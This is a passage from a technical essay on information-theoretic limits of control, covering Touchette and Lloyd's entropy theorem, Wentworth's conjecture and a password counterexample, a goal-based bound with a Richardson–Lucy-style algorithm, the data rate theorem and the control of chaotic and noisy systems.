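p(x | a) = p(a | x) p(x) / p(a).

The robot stays put only if it starts in rooms 1 to 4, so in those cases the starting entropy is 2 bits instead of 3.

Next, imagine a blind policy that always takes action a, in a world where the starting state has the distribution p(x | a). It would produce exactly the same final distribution. The sighted policy therefore can't remove more entropy on these occasions than a blind policy could:

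H(X | a) − H(X′ | a) ≤ ΔH_blind.

This step requires the blind term to cover every starting distribution, because after an observation p(x | a) may differ greatly from the original p(x). In the example, both sides are zero because four possible starting rooms lead to four possible final rooms.

We then average over the actions, weighting each by how often the policy takes it:

H(X | A) − H(X′ | A) ≤ ΔH_blind.

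Finally, knowing the action can't make an observer more uncertain about the final state on average, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | A). Replacing H(X′ | A) with H(X′) can only lower the left-hand side:

H(X | A) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind.

Adding the mutual information, H(X) − H(X | A), to both sides gives the theorem. (The last lines of the published proof mislabel the blind term as "closed" instead of "open".) In the example, the robot ends up in one of rooms 1 to 4 after either action, so the final entropy is 2 bits, and the policy has removed one bit using one bit of observation.

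If we keep the quantities that the proof discards, we get an exact equation:

ΔH = I(X; A) − I(X′; A) + [H(X | A) − H(X′ | A)].

A policy can thus fall short of the limit in two ways. The final state may still depend on which action the policy took, which makes I(X′; A) positive. The actions may also remove less entropy, when the policy takes them, than the best blind policy removes from its ideal starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd prove a special case, in which every action removes the same amount of entropy whether the policy is blind or sighted. A policy then reaches the limit exactly when the final state is independent of the action.

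The theorem has a quantum version that uses quantum definitions of entropy and mutual information. Girolami and colleagues conjecture that quantum correlations between the regulator and the disturbance could help with control.

### The controlled-NOT gate: one bit for one bit

The simplest example is a one-bit system with two actions. Action 0 leaves the bit alone and action 1 flips it, as in a controlled-NOT gate. Each action sends different starting states to different final states, so the blind term is zero. Flipping the bit at random can even increase its entropy. If the bit starts as 0 with probability 0.9, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and flipping it with probability 0.5 raises this to 1 bit.

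A policy with a perfect sensor flips the bit only when it is 1, so the final state is always 0. If the two starting values are equally likely, the sensor provides one bit of information and the policy removes one bit of entropy, which is the most the bound allows.

Now suppose the sensor is wrong with probability e. The bit ends up as 1 exactly when the sensor is wrong, so the final entropy is

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

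If the starting values are equally likely, the sensor supplies 1 − h(e) bits of information and the policy removes the same amount of entropy. With 1% errors, both amounts are 0.919 bits. A sensor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. The policy again removes the full bit, but the final state is now always 1.

The limit can be out of reach if the starting values aren't equally likely. Suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.1 and the sensor is wrong one time in ten. The reading supplies 0.21 bits of information, but if the agent flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, the final bit is still 1 with probability 0.1, so its entropy hasn't fallen. Flipping doesn't help because false alarms are as common as true ones, which makes the bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the sensor reads 1. When the sensor reads 0, the bit is nearly always 0. No other use of the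 readings would lower the entropy either.

In other cases, the information is useful but the policy wastes it. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures a system's distance from a target and moves it back by the measured amount. If the position and the sensor's error both follow normal distributions with the same variance, the reading provides half a bit of information about the position. But moving the system by the full reading removes no entropy, because it replaces the original displacement with the sensor's error, which is just as large on average. Moving it by half the reading halves the variance and removes half a bit, which is the limit. If the position has variance P and the error has variance N, the best policy moves the system by P/(P + N) times the reading.

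### The five-bit guessing game

Most policies don't reach the limit. Suppose a computer picks a five-bit string at random and a player enters a guess. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the string it picked if the guess is wrong. The player wants to minimize the output's entropy.

A blind player can lower the entropy very little. Guessing 11111 every time turns that string into 00000 and leaves the others alone, so the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. The blind term in the theorem is 1 bit, larger than this 0.06-bit reduction, because it allows for other starting distributions. If the computer picked only 00000 and 11111, equally often, the same guess would remove a full bit. No blind policy can do better, since any guess sends at most two strings to the same output.

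A sighted player sees the first few bits of the string, copies them and fills the remaining places with ones. The mutual information between the guess and the string equals the number of bits seen. The last column of the table gives the lower bound on mutual information that can be inferred from the entropy removed alone. This bound is the entropy removed minus the blind term, or zero if that difference is negative.

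| Bits seen | Entropy left | Entropy removed | Information we can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A player who sees three bits performs no better than a blind player could under ideal conditions, so we can't infer that this player has seen anything. A player who sees four bits guesses right half the time and leaves 2.83 bits of entropy, from which we can infer only 1.17 of the 4 bits. Seeing the fifth bit removes the remaining 2.83 bits. This doesn't violate the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not how much each extra bit removes once the player has seen the others.

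The exact equation accounts for the 2.83 bits that we fail to infer in the four-bit case. About 1.89 of them are still in the output, because any output other than 00000 shows which string the player narrowly missed, and so which guess the player made. The other 0.94 come from the blind term, which allows each guess to remove a full bit, although in this game the guesses remove only 0.06 bits on average once we condition on them.

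If we also have a record of the guesses, we can use H(X′ | A) instead of H(X′), which raises the inferred amount to 3.06 bits. But with records of both the guesses and the strings, we could measure the mutual information directly, so the theorem is most useful when we can observe the environment but not the agent's actions.

Changing the starting distribution works better. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the starting entropy is 4 bits, and the player who sees the first four bits is always right. The same policy now removes 4 bits, and we can infer 3 of them.

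We can also penalize wrong guesses by making the computer respond to them with a random choice from the 31 strings other than 00000. A blind player then can't reduce entropy, because wrong guesses add at least as much uncertainty as lucky guesses remove. With all 32 strings equally likely, the player who sees four bits removes 1.52 bits of entropy. Since the blind term is now zero, we can infer that this player observed at least 1.52 bits. If the strings all end in 1, the player removes 4 bits, and we can infer exactly the 4 bits it saw. A test for whether a system observes its environment should therefore use conditions in which a blind policy would do badly but a policy using the suspected observations could succeed.

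### Why the same starting distribution isn't enough

Comparing a sighted policy with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution would be more natural, and would often give a stronger result. In the original guessing game, the blind term would fall from 1 bit to 0.06 bits, and we could infer 2.11 bits for the player who sees four.

The stronger version is false. Suppose the computer in the scrambling game picks 01111 or 11111 with equal probability. The starting entropy is 1 bit. A player who sees only the first bit always guesses right, so the output is always 00000 and observing one bit has removed one bit of entropy.

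A blind player guesses right half the time, so the output is 00000 with probability 1/2 and otherwise one of the other 31 strings, all equally likely. Its entropy is 1 + ½ log₂ 31 ≈ 3.48 bits, so the best blind policy from this starting distribution adds 2.48 bits. According to the stronger version, a player who observes one bit should add at least 1.48 bits, but the sighted player removes one bit.

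This happens because the observation changes the situation in which each action takes place, as well as helping the player choose between actions. Entering the string is safe once the player knows it, but would be a gamble for someone who didn't. The theorem allows for this by letting the blind policy start from a known string too, which makes the blind term zero and the limit of one bit correct. Touchette and Lloyd didn't specify a range of starting distributions when they defined the blind term in 2000, but their 2004 paper does, and anyone who applies the theorem should use the later definition.

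### When the inference fails

Observing the environment doesn't guarantee that entropy will fall. Suppose a player of the original game sees all five bits and then enters the opposite of each. The guess has 5 bits of mutual information with the string, but it is always wrong, so the player removes no entropy and does worse than someone who guesses 11111 blindly. Information is also useless if the agent's actions don't affect the outcome. The theorem gives only the minimum information a policy must have used to lower entropy. With other goals, such as opening a lock with a password, one bit can be worth far more.

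A fall in entropy doesn't guarantee that the agent observed anything, either. If the computer always outputs 00000, all 5 bits disappear whatever the player does. If it outputs 00000 only when the player enters a special reset code, a player who knows the code removes 5 bits without seeing the string. Such actions, which Touchette and Lloyd call dissipative, require no information about the starting state, although they release heat in a physical system. In both cases the blind term is 5 bits, so the theorem correctly gives no evidence of observation. But an investigator who didn't know about the reset code would set the blind term too low and wrongly conclude that the player had seen the string.

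The description of the starting state also has to include everything relevant that the agent observes. Suppose the robot passes through a revolving door that sends it to the left or right wing at random, wherever it started. The dispatcher watches the door and orders the robot to cross over if it enters the right wing, so it always ends in the left wing. This removes one bit of entropy, although the commands have no mutual information with the starting wing and no blind policy could have removed any entropy.

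The example breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, so it doesn't refute the theorem. Touchette and Lloyd assume that whatever makes the dynamics random is independent of the action, but here the dispatcher reacts to the door's setting. The theorem applies if we count that setting as part of the starting state. The starting entropy is then 2 bits and the final entropy is zero. Each command sends two of the four starting combinations to each wing, so the blind term is 1 bit. The theorem therefore implies that the dispatcher observed at least 1 bit, which is correct. The same problem arises whenever an agent responds to disturbances along the way, as a pilot does to gusts of wind.

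Even a correct calculation doesn't show where the information came from. If a timetable determines both the robot's starting room each morning and the dispatcher's command, the room and the command have mutual information even though the dispatcher never checks where the robot is. To rule this out, an experimenter can place the robot in a random room and see whether the command changes.

Finally, we have to estimate the entropies from a limited number of trials, and small samples make the final entropy look too low. Ten rounds of the guessing game can produce at most ten different outputs, so the entropy of the observed frequencies can't exceed log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A player who never guesses right would seem to have removed at least 1.7 of the 5 bits. Since the blind term is only 1 bit, we would wrongly infer that the player had seen part of the string. With 300 rounds, this error averages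 less than a tenth of a bit.

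## Goals other than low entropy, and cases where one bit buys many

Most agents aren't trying to make the world predictable. A dispatcher who wants the robot in room 3 gains nothing if it reliably arrives in room 5, even though entropy falls just as much. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses Wentworth's split of expected utility into certainty and fit to the goal to justify studying entropy, but Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits only the gain in certainty. When an agent wants a particular outcome, one bit of observation may still yield at most one bit, or it may yield half a million, depending on what we count.

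### Why the expected-utility version is empty

If we replace the entropy removed in the theorem with the gain in expected utility, E[u(X′)] − E[u(X)], the gain is at most the best blind gain from any starting distribution. Adding a term that grows with I(X; A), as in the original theorem, also gives a true bound, but the term is never needed.

A policy's gain is an average of the gains from each combination of starting state and action, so it can't exceed the largest of those gains. Suppose the largest gain comes from taking action a₀ in state x₀. A blind policy that always takes a₀, in a world that always starts in x₀, achieves that gain, so no sighted policy can beat it.

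On the ring of eight rooms, let room 3 be worth 1 and the others 0. If the robot always starts in room 2, the blind policy "move one room clockwise" gains 1. If the robot is equally likely to start in any room, a dispatcher who sees everything gains only 7/8 on average, because the robot sometimes starts in room 3. We therefore can't infer from the size of the gain that the dispatcher has seen anything. Wentworth's description length has the same defect, since it is also an average over outcomes. Entropy avoids it because a known starting state has no entropy to remove.

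Fixing the starting distribution gives a limit that isn't empty:

E[u] sighted − E[u] best blind ≤ (u_max − u_min) · √(I(X; A)/2), with I in nats.

The bound comes from comparing the sighted policy with a blind one that takes each action as often as the sighted one does. The KL divergence between their joint distributions of state and action is I(X; A), so the square-root limit on reward from selection applies, with σ equal to half the range of utilities. One bit can therefore raise the chance of success by at most 0.59. In the controlled-NOT example, it raises the chance from 0.5 to 1.

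Under this limit, the utility an agent can gain per bit depends on the stakes. For someone choosing between two doors, one of which hides a billion dollars, a single bit is worth half a billion.

### Wentworth's conjecture and the password

Wentworth conjectured that observing one more bit lets an agent perform at most one additional bit of optimization.

In his model, the agent receives a random goal G, a long string of fair coin tosses. It may also observe a variable O, which is independent of the goal. It chooses an action A, and the outcome Y depends on A, O and perhaps some noise. The number of bits of optimization is the largest I(G; Y) that any policy can achieve, which is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. For a blind agent, this is the ordinary channel capacity from actions to outcomes. A sighted agent chooses a rule for responding to O instead of a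 single action, so the relevant capacity runs from rules to outcomes. The conjecture was

capacity with O − capacity without O ≤ H(O).

Let an agent's action A and a variable O each be one bit, with O set by a fair coin flip. The outcome Y is 0 if A and O match and 1 if they differ. An agent that can't see O has zero capacity to control Y, because Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. An agent that sees O has a capacity of one bit, because it can produce 0 by copying O or 1 by choosing the opposite value.

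But the conjecture is false. Wentworth's counterexample, which grew out of attempts by the commenter Yair Halberstadt, is a channel that carries a million-bit message if the sender also enters the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. All passwords are equally likely, so a blind agent guesses the password with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and has a capacity of about a billionth of a bit. An agent that knows the password has a capacity of a million bits, or 20,000 for every bit observed.

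We can also calculate the capacity of an agent that knows part of the password and guesses the rest.

| Bits of the password known | Chance of getting through | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.0000000009 |
| 30 | about 1 in a million | 0.95 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Each additional bit doubles the capacity. The first 30 bits together add less than one bit of capacity, while the last adds half a million bits.

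### How much one bit can buy

Wentworth then asked how fast the gain can grow. Doubling can't be the whole rule, because in the parity example one observed bit raises the capacity from zero to one. There is a limit, though one commenter saw no reason to expect any, whether a factor of two or a hundred. It follows from another commenter's remark that a blind agent can always guess what it would have observed.

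Suppose O has k possible values, and a sighted policy assigns an action to each. A blind agent that picks one of these k actions at random has a 1/k chance of picking the one the sighted policy would have taken, so every outcome is at least 1/k as likely as under the sighted policy. Observing b bits distinguishes 2ᵇ cases, so it can multiply the chance of any chosen outcome by at most 2ᵇ compared with the best blind policy. For a fixed target, one bit of observation therefore still adds at most one bit of optimization power, which is measured on a logarithmic scale. Seeing which half of the ring the robot is in can at most double its chance of reaching room 3, from 1/8 to 1/4. The password raises the chance of delivering a given message from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1, a factor of 2⁵⁰.

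Capacity measures control over many possible targets at once, so the limit on it is looser:

C_sighted ≤ k · C_blind + log₂ k + 1.44.

For the proof, let r be the distribution of outcomes when a blind agent uses its full capacity. By a standard property of capacity, any blind policy's outcome distribution has a KL divergence from r of at most C_blind. This includes the agent that guesses among k actions, whose outcome distribution is a mixture with weight 1/k on the sighted policy's distribution. Splitting a mixture into two parts raises the average divergence by at most h(1/k), the entropy of a coin with that bias, so the sighted policy's divergence from r is at most k · [C_blind + h(1/k)]. C_sighted can't exceed the largest divergence of any sighted policy, so it is also at most this value, which is no larger than the right-hand side of the limit.

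For one observed bit, the limit is 2 · C_blind + 2, so a single bit can add half a million bits of capacity only for an agent that already has about half a million.

### Leverage needs a lock

A follow-up post to Wentworth's question examines what an agent needs besides the password. Its model world is a row of N bits that changes through a fixed series of reversible operations. The agent observes some bits and sets others to control a target region. The agent also has some "fuel", bits that start in a known state. The basic operation is a controlled swap, which exchanges two bits if a third is 1.

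Three controlled swaps make a lock with a one-bit key. Two of them use a pair of fuel bits to record whether the key matches the lock, and the third swaps a bit into the target if the key matches. This leaves the fuel bits in an unknown state, so the agent can't reuse them. Reversible laws of physics therefore don't rule out leverage. How much fuel the lock uses depends on the basic operation. If the basic operation were a swap with two controls, which is also reversible, the lock would take one operation and no fuel.

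The agent also has to know how the lock works. It takes 20 bits to specify one position in a row of a million, so the three swaps take 180 bits to describe. The two-control version needs only one operation for each target bit, but controlling a thousand target bits that way takes 80,000 bits to describe. When every operation is listed separately, the agent's knowledge of the rules always takes more bits than it controls. Regular rules can be much shorter. An instruction like "Do the same for the next thousand positions" reduces the description to about 90 bits. The post compares this to the laws of nature, which are the same everywhere, so a short description of them gives a lot of control.

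The post concludes that a few bits can have a large effect only if the world is already set up for it. One critic went further, arguing that if a button opens or closes a whole row of doors, whoever installed it did nearly all the optimizing, and whoever presses it makes a one-bit choice. This is right about the button but not about the million-bit channel, because someone with the password can choose any message. Another commenter gave the example of a 40-bit login for an online game account, which gives access to enormous resources, but only to someone who already knows the game.

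Wentworth's own examples are that knowing Maxwell's equations makes electronics possible, and that knowing the right catalyst for the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer, helps feed much of the world. Neither involves a lock that someone built. The reply was that both are facts about the world's laws, not its current state, and that people needed many experiments to learn them.

Information about an environment's laws must be measured separately from information about its state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures what a policy reveals about the laws. Suppose an environment has n states and m actions, and all possible dynamics are equally likely beforehand. Observing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward then provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the dynamics.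 For eight rooms and four actions, that is 16 bits. If a robot with such a policy started in the same room every day, its first action would have no mutual information with its starting state.

The argument about locks is a good guide to where leverage occurs, but it doesn't limit how much there can be. It lacks a definition of "natural" laws that would show whether locks could arise by themselves. Wentworth considered counting the whole world, including the agent, so that gains in one place would have to be offset elsewhere. The difficulty he saw is that the policy would then be part of the world, so its mutual information with the world would be its own entropy.

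### Why the password doesn't refute Touchette and Lloyd

A variant of the password example seems to break the entropy theorem. Suppose a register holds a million random bits. Entering the right password replaces them with the agent's message, and entering a wrong one leaves them unchanged. An agent that knows the password removes a million bits of entropy after observing only 50 bits, while a blind agent facing a random password removes almost none.

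Wentworth's baseline keeps the password random, but the theorem's blind term covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password never changes. A blind policy that always enters this fixed password removes the full million bits, so the theorem allows a sighted policy to remove up to 1,000,050 bits.

| | Touchette and Lloyd | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Entropy that one policy removes | Capacity to produce different outcomes for different goals |
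| Password in the blind baseline | May be fixed | Always random |
| Blind baseline for the register | 1,000,000 bits | About a billionth of a bit |
| With the password | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The two quantities can also differ for the same agent. If the agent knows the password and writes a randomly chosen message, the register is as unpredictable afterwards as before. The agent has removed no entropy but has used its full capacity, like the dispatcher who picks rooms at random.

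### A theorem for agents with a goal

In August 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail Research, which studies the theory of agents, published a theorem about agents that steer towards a goal. The theorem gives a lower bound on the information that such an agent's policy must have about its environment.

The goal is a distribution g(y | x) over outcomes y for each starting state x. It can put all its weight on one outcome, but it doesn't have to. In poker, the best strategy for a fairly strong hand mixes raising, calling and folding, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. A policy's loss is the average KL divergence between the goal and what the policy produces:

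L(π) = Σ p(x) · D(g(· | x) ‖ p_π(· | x)).

If the goal is a single outcome, the loss is the average of −ln(chance of success) over the starting states.

The theorem compares the policy with a blurred copy of itself. Let W be the part of the information about X that we grant the agent from the outset, such as a weather forecast, or nothing at all. The blurred policy sees only W and takes each action as often as the original does on occasions with the same W:

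π_W(a | w) = Σ p(x | w) · π(a | x), summed over x.

Suppose it rains on half of all days and someone takes an umbrella only on those days. If W is empty, the blurred version of this person takes an umbrella on a random half of days. The theorem, with everything in nats, is

I(X; A | W) ≥ L(π_W) − L(π) − c√L(π).

The left-hand side is the information that the action carries about the state beyond what W already provides. The last term is a correction for policies that don't meet the goal exactly. One value of c that works is

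c = √(E[(ln p(X | W))²] / 2) + 2√2/e,

so the correction is larger when there are many possible states.

For the proof, fix a starting state x and let p and q be the outcome distributions of the original and blurred policies. Their losses differ by Σ g(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]. If the original policy meets the goal exactly, then g = p and the difference is D(p ‖ q). This can't exceed the divergence between the two policies' action distributions, because passing both through the same dynamics can't make them easier to tell apart. Averaged over starting states, the divergence between the action distributions equals I(X; A | W).

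If the policy misses the goal slightly, replacing g with p introduces an error. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between g and p in terms of the square root of their KL divergence. Blurring limits the logarithm, because the blurred policy still does what the original would do in state x with probability at least p(x | w), so the ratio p(y)/q(y) is at most 1/p(x | w). The correction covers the remaining error.

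To calculate L(π_W), we need to know what the agent does. If we don't know that, we can replace L(π_W) with L*, the lowest loss of any policy that sees only W. This makes the bound weaker but still valid, and L* depends only on the dynamics, the starting distribution and the goal.

There is a simple algorithm for finding L*. Start with all m actions equally likely, then repeatedly multiply the probability of each action by

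M(a) = Σ p(x | w) · g(y | x) · p(y | a, x) / p_π(y | x), summed over x and y.

This factor is large for actions that produce wanted outcomes the current policy rarely produces. Astronomers use the same method, the Richardson–Lucy algorithm, to sharpen blurred images. After t updates, the loss is within ln m/(t + 1) of L*. If W is empty, the loss is also within the logarithm of the largest M(a) of L*, so we can stop once no factor is much above 1. The algorithm requires that, from each state, every outcome wanted in that state can be reached by some action. Touchette and Lloyd's blind term is often harder to find, because it requires searching over all starting distributions.

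### Taking an umbrella

Suppose it rains half the time. The agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. Its goal is to be outside with an umbrella if and only if it is raining. The only outcomes are success and failure, and the agent succeeds 99% of the time whether or not it rains.

We can infer nothing from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem here. Staying at home always leads to failure, so a blind policy of always staying at home removes the full bit of uncertainty about the weather, and the blind term is one bit. The agent removes only 0.919 bits, which is less. This holds even though the agent never stays at home. If that option didn't exist, the blind term would be zero and we could infer all 0.919 bits.

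For the goal-based theorem, let W be empty. The algorithm begins with a probability of 1/3 for each action. The factors are 1.5 for each way of going out and zero for staying at home, so a single update gives the best blind policy, which is to toss a coin about the umbrella. Its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The agent's loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010, and with c ≈ 1.53 the correction is 0.153. We can infer

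0.693 − 0.010 − 0.153 = 0.530 nats, or 0.76 bits.

If all the agent's failures come from making the wrong choice about the umbrella, its actions contain 0.919 bits of information about the weather. We need the correction because without it we would infer 0.99 bits, which is too high. But the correction grows quickly as performance gets worse. At 90% success we can infer only 0.13 of the actual 0.53 bits, and at 87% we can infer none.

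### Repairing a service with six faults

The second example is a service that can break down in six ways. In this version with round numbers, faults 1 and 2 each have probability 1/4 and the other four each have probability 1/8. An operator has five repair actions and always restores the service.

| Action | Faults it repairs | Factor M(a) at the first update | Probability in the best blind policy |
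|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| B | 2 | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.9375 | 1/4 |
| D | 5 and 6 | 0.9375 | 1/4 |
| E | 4 and 5 | 0.625 | 0 |

The fault has 2.5 bits of entropy and the outcome has none, so the operator removes 2.5 bits. But action A always fails on five of the faults. If those five were the only faults and were equally likely, always choosing A would remove log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, because the service would stay broken every time. From Touchette and Lloyd's theorem we can therefore infer only that the operator has at least 0.18 bits of information about the fault.

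The operator's loss is zero, so the goal-based theorem applies without correction and the operator's information about the fault is at least L*. Choosing among the five actions at random has a loss of 2.07 bits. The largest factor is 1.25, so L* is at least 2.07 − log₂ 1.25 = 1.75 bits before any updates. One update raises this lower bound to 1.93 bits, and the exact value of L* is 2 bits. An operator who uses only actions A to D has exactly 2 bits of information about the fault, so the theorem's bound can't be improved.

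The goal-based theorem is sometimes weaker than the entropy theorem. Suppose a robot on the ring moves to room 3 from a random starting room and succeeds nine times in ten, with its misses spread evenly. We can infer 2.25 bits from the entropy theorem, whose blind term is zero, but only 1.67 bits from the goal-based theorem because of its correction. The goal-based theorem is stronger for the password. If an agent always writes a given message to the register, we can infer nothing from the entropy theorem, because the blind term is a million bits. The best blind policy for this goal succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so L* is 50 bits and we can infer exactly the 50 bits that the agent needed.

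### What the goal-based theorem leaves out

The loss is infinite if there is even one possible state in which the policy never produces a wanted outcome. An operator who repairs five of the faults perfectly and never repairs the sixth has clearly observed something, but the theorem gives no bound. An investigator could get a bound by analysing the five repaired faults separately.

We also need the success rate for each starting state, whereas the entropy theorem requires only the overall distributions before and after. No finite number of trials can establish that the loss is exactly zero. If an agent chooses correctly on 300 rainy days and 300 dry ones, its failure rate in either weather could still be about 1%, so it would be safer to infer 0.76 bits than the full bit that perfect performance would imply.

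The baseline can be very good if the surroundings already contain the answer. Suppose a system labels pictures of cats and dogs, which are equally common, and can accept an existing label that is right 99% of the time. A policy that always accepts it without looking at the picture has a loss of only 0.010 nats. If the system labels every picture correctly, we can infer just 0.014 bits from L*. If we also know that it never used the existing labels, we can compare it with its blurred copy, which labels pictures at random, and infer a full bit.

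The mutual information in the theorem is about the state, so it doesn't measure how well an agent understands the dynamics. The fellowship post illustrates this with an imagined agent that reliably solves a Rubik's cube but gets stuck when an experimenter stops it from turning one face clockwise. An agent that understood the cube would still solve it, using more moves, because three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn. The algorithm also works with a restricted set of actions, so the experimenter can calculate how well an agent could do under such a rule.

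Like the entropy theorem, this one treats the agent's behaviour as a single action with a single result, so it doesn't cover a pilot who has to keep responding to gusts.

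## Holding a system on course over time: noise, instability and chaos

A pilot flying through gusts can't rely on a single observation. Each gust adds new uncertainty, so the pilot has to keep observing and correcting, and the limit on control becomes a rate, in bits per unit of time. This rate depends on how quickly the aircraft would go off course if the pilot let go of the controls. Gusts would push it away, and if the aircraft is unstable, any existing error would also grow.

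### The data rate theorem

Reversing a trailer is hard because it swings further out of line unless the driver corrects it. Suppose a robot backs a trailer along a corridor, and the angle between them doubles every second if the robot doesn't steer. At first the robot knows only that the angle lies in a range 2 degrees wide. A second later, the range has stretched to 4 degrees. A one-bit message from a sensor on the trailer can identify the correct half, which shrinks the range to 2 degrees again, and the robot can then steer to center the range on zero. One bit per second is just enough to stop the range from growing over time. With any less, it grows without limit, however well the robot steers.

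In general, if errors grow by a factor a in each step, the range becomes a times as wide, and a message of R bits divides it into 2^R parts. A system with several dimensions has a growth factor for each direction (the size of an eigenvalue, in the language of matrices), and the region of uncertainty expands by the product of the factors above 1. The data rate theorem therefore requires

R > Σ log₂ |aᵢ| bits per step, summed over the directions in which errors grow.

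Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit Nair and Evans with showing that this condition is necessary and sufficient. A system with growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The direction with a factor of 0.5 needs none, because errors in it die out by themselves.

Extra bits buy accuracy. If bumps in the floor can shift the state anywhere within a range of width W in each step, the uncertainty settles where stretching, cutting and bumps balance:

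width = W / (1 − 2^−(R−H)), where H = log₂ a.

According to Gupta and Murray's *Lecture Summary*, this is the best possible result for a one-dimensional system. Suppose the bumps move the trailer by up to half a degree either way, so that W is 1 degree. At 1.1 bits per second the range is about 15 degrees wide, at 2 bits it is 2 degrees, and at 3 bits it is 1.33. No rate brings it below 1 degree, because the latest bump always comes after the latest message. The rate only has to hold as a long-run average, so later messages can make up for a few missed ones.

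Real disturbances may have no maximum size. For random disturbances of this kind, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, find exactly how many different messages the sensor must be able to send in each step. This number is the growth factor *a* rounded down to a whole number, plus one. The trailer, with a growth factor of 2, needs three messages, although log₂ 2 is only one bit, which can distinguish two. With a growth factor of 1.5, two messages are enough. Their sensor switches to a coarser scale when a large bump throws the trailer outside the expected range, and zooms in again once the robot has recovered.

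If a radio link garbles some messages, a good average rate isn't enough, because the error from any misread message doubles every second until a later message corrects it. The chance that an old message is still misread must also fall quickly over time. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* works out how quickly, and shows that the rate at which the link can send data while meeting this requirement must exceed the growth rate of the errors.

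### The logistic map

Chaotic systems magnify small errors too, but their paths fold back on themselves and so stay within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average growth of a small error in bits per step, so nearby paths separate by an average factor of 2^λ per step.

Touchette and Lloyd use the logistic map as their example:

xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ).

At r = 4, the logistic map's Lyapunov exponent is exactly one bit per step, so a small difference between two starting values doubles, on average, with each step. A difference of 0.0001 grows to the size of the whole range, from 0 to 1, in about 13 steps.

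The value 0.75 maps to itself, but the system never stays there, because any small error doubles at each step. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke invented a way to hold a chaotic system at such a point. The controller waits until x happens to come close, then adjusts r slightly in proportion to the remaining distance. With r at 4, the map sends 0.751 to 0.748, twice as far from the target. Raising r to 4.011 for that one step sends it to 0.75 instead.

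A controller that can't observe the system can't prevent the stretching. Its best strategy is to always choose the value of r with the smallest exponent, λ_min, and the entropy still rises by λ_min bits per step. By the one-step theorem, a controller needs at least λ_min bits of information per step to stop this rise.

For example, suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width 0.01, and the exponent is one bit. A one-bit measurement narrows the interval to 0.005, the map stretches it back to 0.01, and the controller aims the result at the target. Touchette and Lloyd observed in simulations that the actual method needs more than this minimum, because it uses different values of r in different parts of the interval, and some stretch more than others.

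The Lyapunov exponent averages the rate of error growth over everywhere the system goes, so it can differ from the rate that matters for holding the system at one point. In the logistic map at r = 4, zero maps to itself, but errors near zero grow fourfold per step. A controller that could push x directly would need two bits per step to keep it there, twice the exponent.

### When the system is noisy as well

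The data rate theorem only separates systems that stay within bounds from systems that run away. It requires no information at all for a stable system, even if noise keeps that system far from where we want it. The bound that Leighton and colleagues proved in 2026 covers accuracy as well:

information rate ≥ passive entropy rate.

The passive entropy rate is how fast the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. The information rate measures how much each new control action reveals about the system's history, beyond what earlier actions revealed.

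The derivation uses short time steps. In each step, the controller shifts the state from x to y, and then the passive dynamics carry it from y to x′. In a steady state, the entropy is the same at the start and end of each step, so the controller has to remove exactly the amount of entropy, ΔS, that the passive dynamics add.

Adding a known number to an unknown one doesn't make it any less uncertain. To someone who knows the shift, y is therefore as uncertain as x was, and the controller can reduce entropy only by choosing shifts that depend on the state. Writing this out with mutual information gives

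ΔS = I(new action; x | earlier actions) + I(x; earlier actions) − I(y; all actions).

The passive dynamics can't increase the mutual information between the state and the record of actions, so I(y; all actions) is at least I(x′; all actions). In a steady state, the latter equals I(x; earlier actions). The last two terms therefore sum to zero or less, so ΔS can't exceed the first term. Dividing by the length of the step gives the bound.

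The result depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. A spring that pulls a particle towards the centre shifts it more when it is further out. If we count the spring as part of the controller, its shifts carry a great deal of information about the particle, even though nothing has measured the particle's position. If we count it as part of the surroundings, it lowers the passive entropy rate and requires no information.

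### The noisy bit and the time-reversal protocol

Suppose a bit flips at random, on average once per unit of time, and a controller tries to keep it at 0. If the bit is at 0 for a fraction p of the time, the bound is

information rate ≥ (2p − 1) · log₂[p/(1 − p)].

| Share of time at 0 | Least information, in bits per unit of time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 6.5 |
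| 99.9% | 9.9 |

At high accuracy, each tenfold reduction in error requires about 3.3 more bits of information. The bit goes wrong about once per unit of time however good the controller is, but a better controller has to catch each error sooner.

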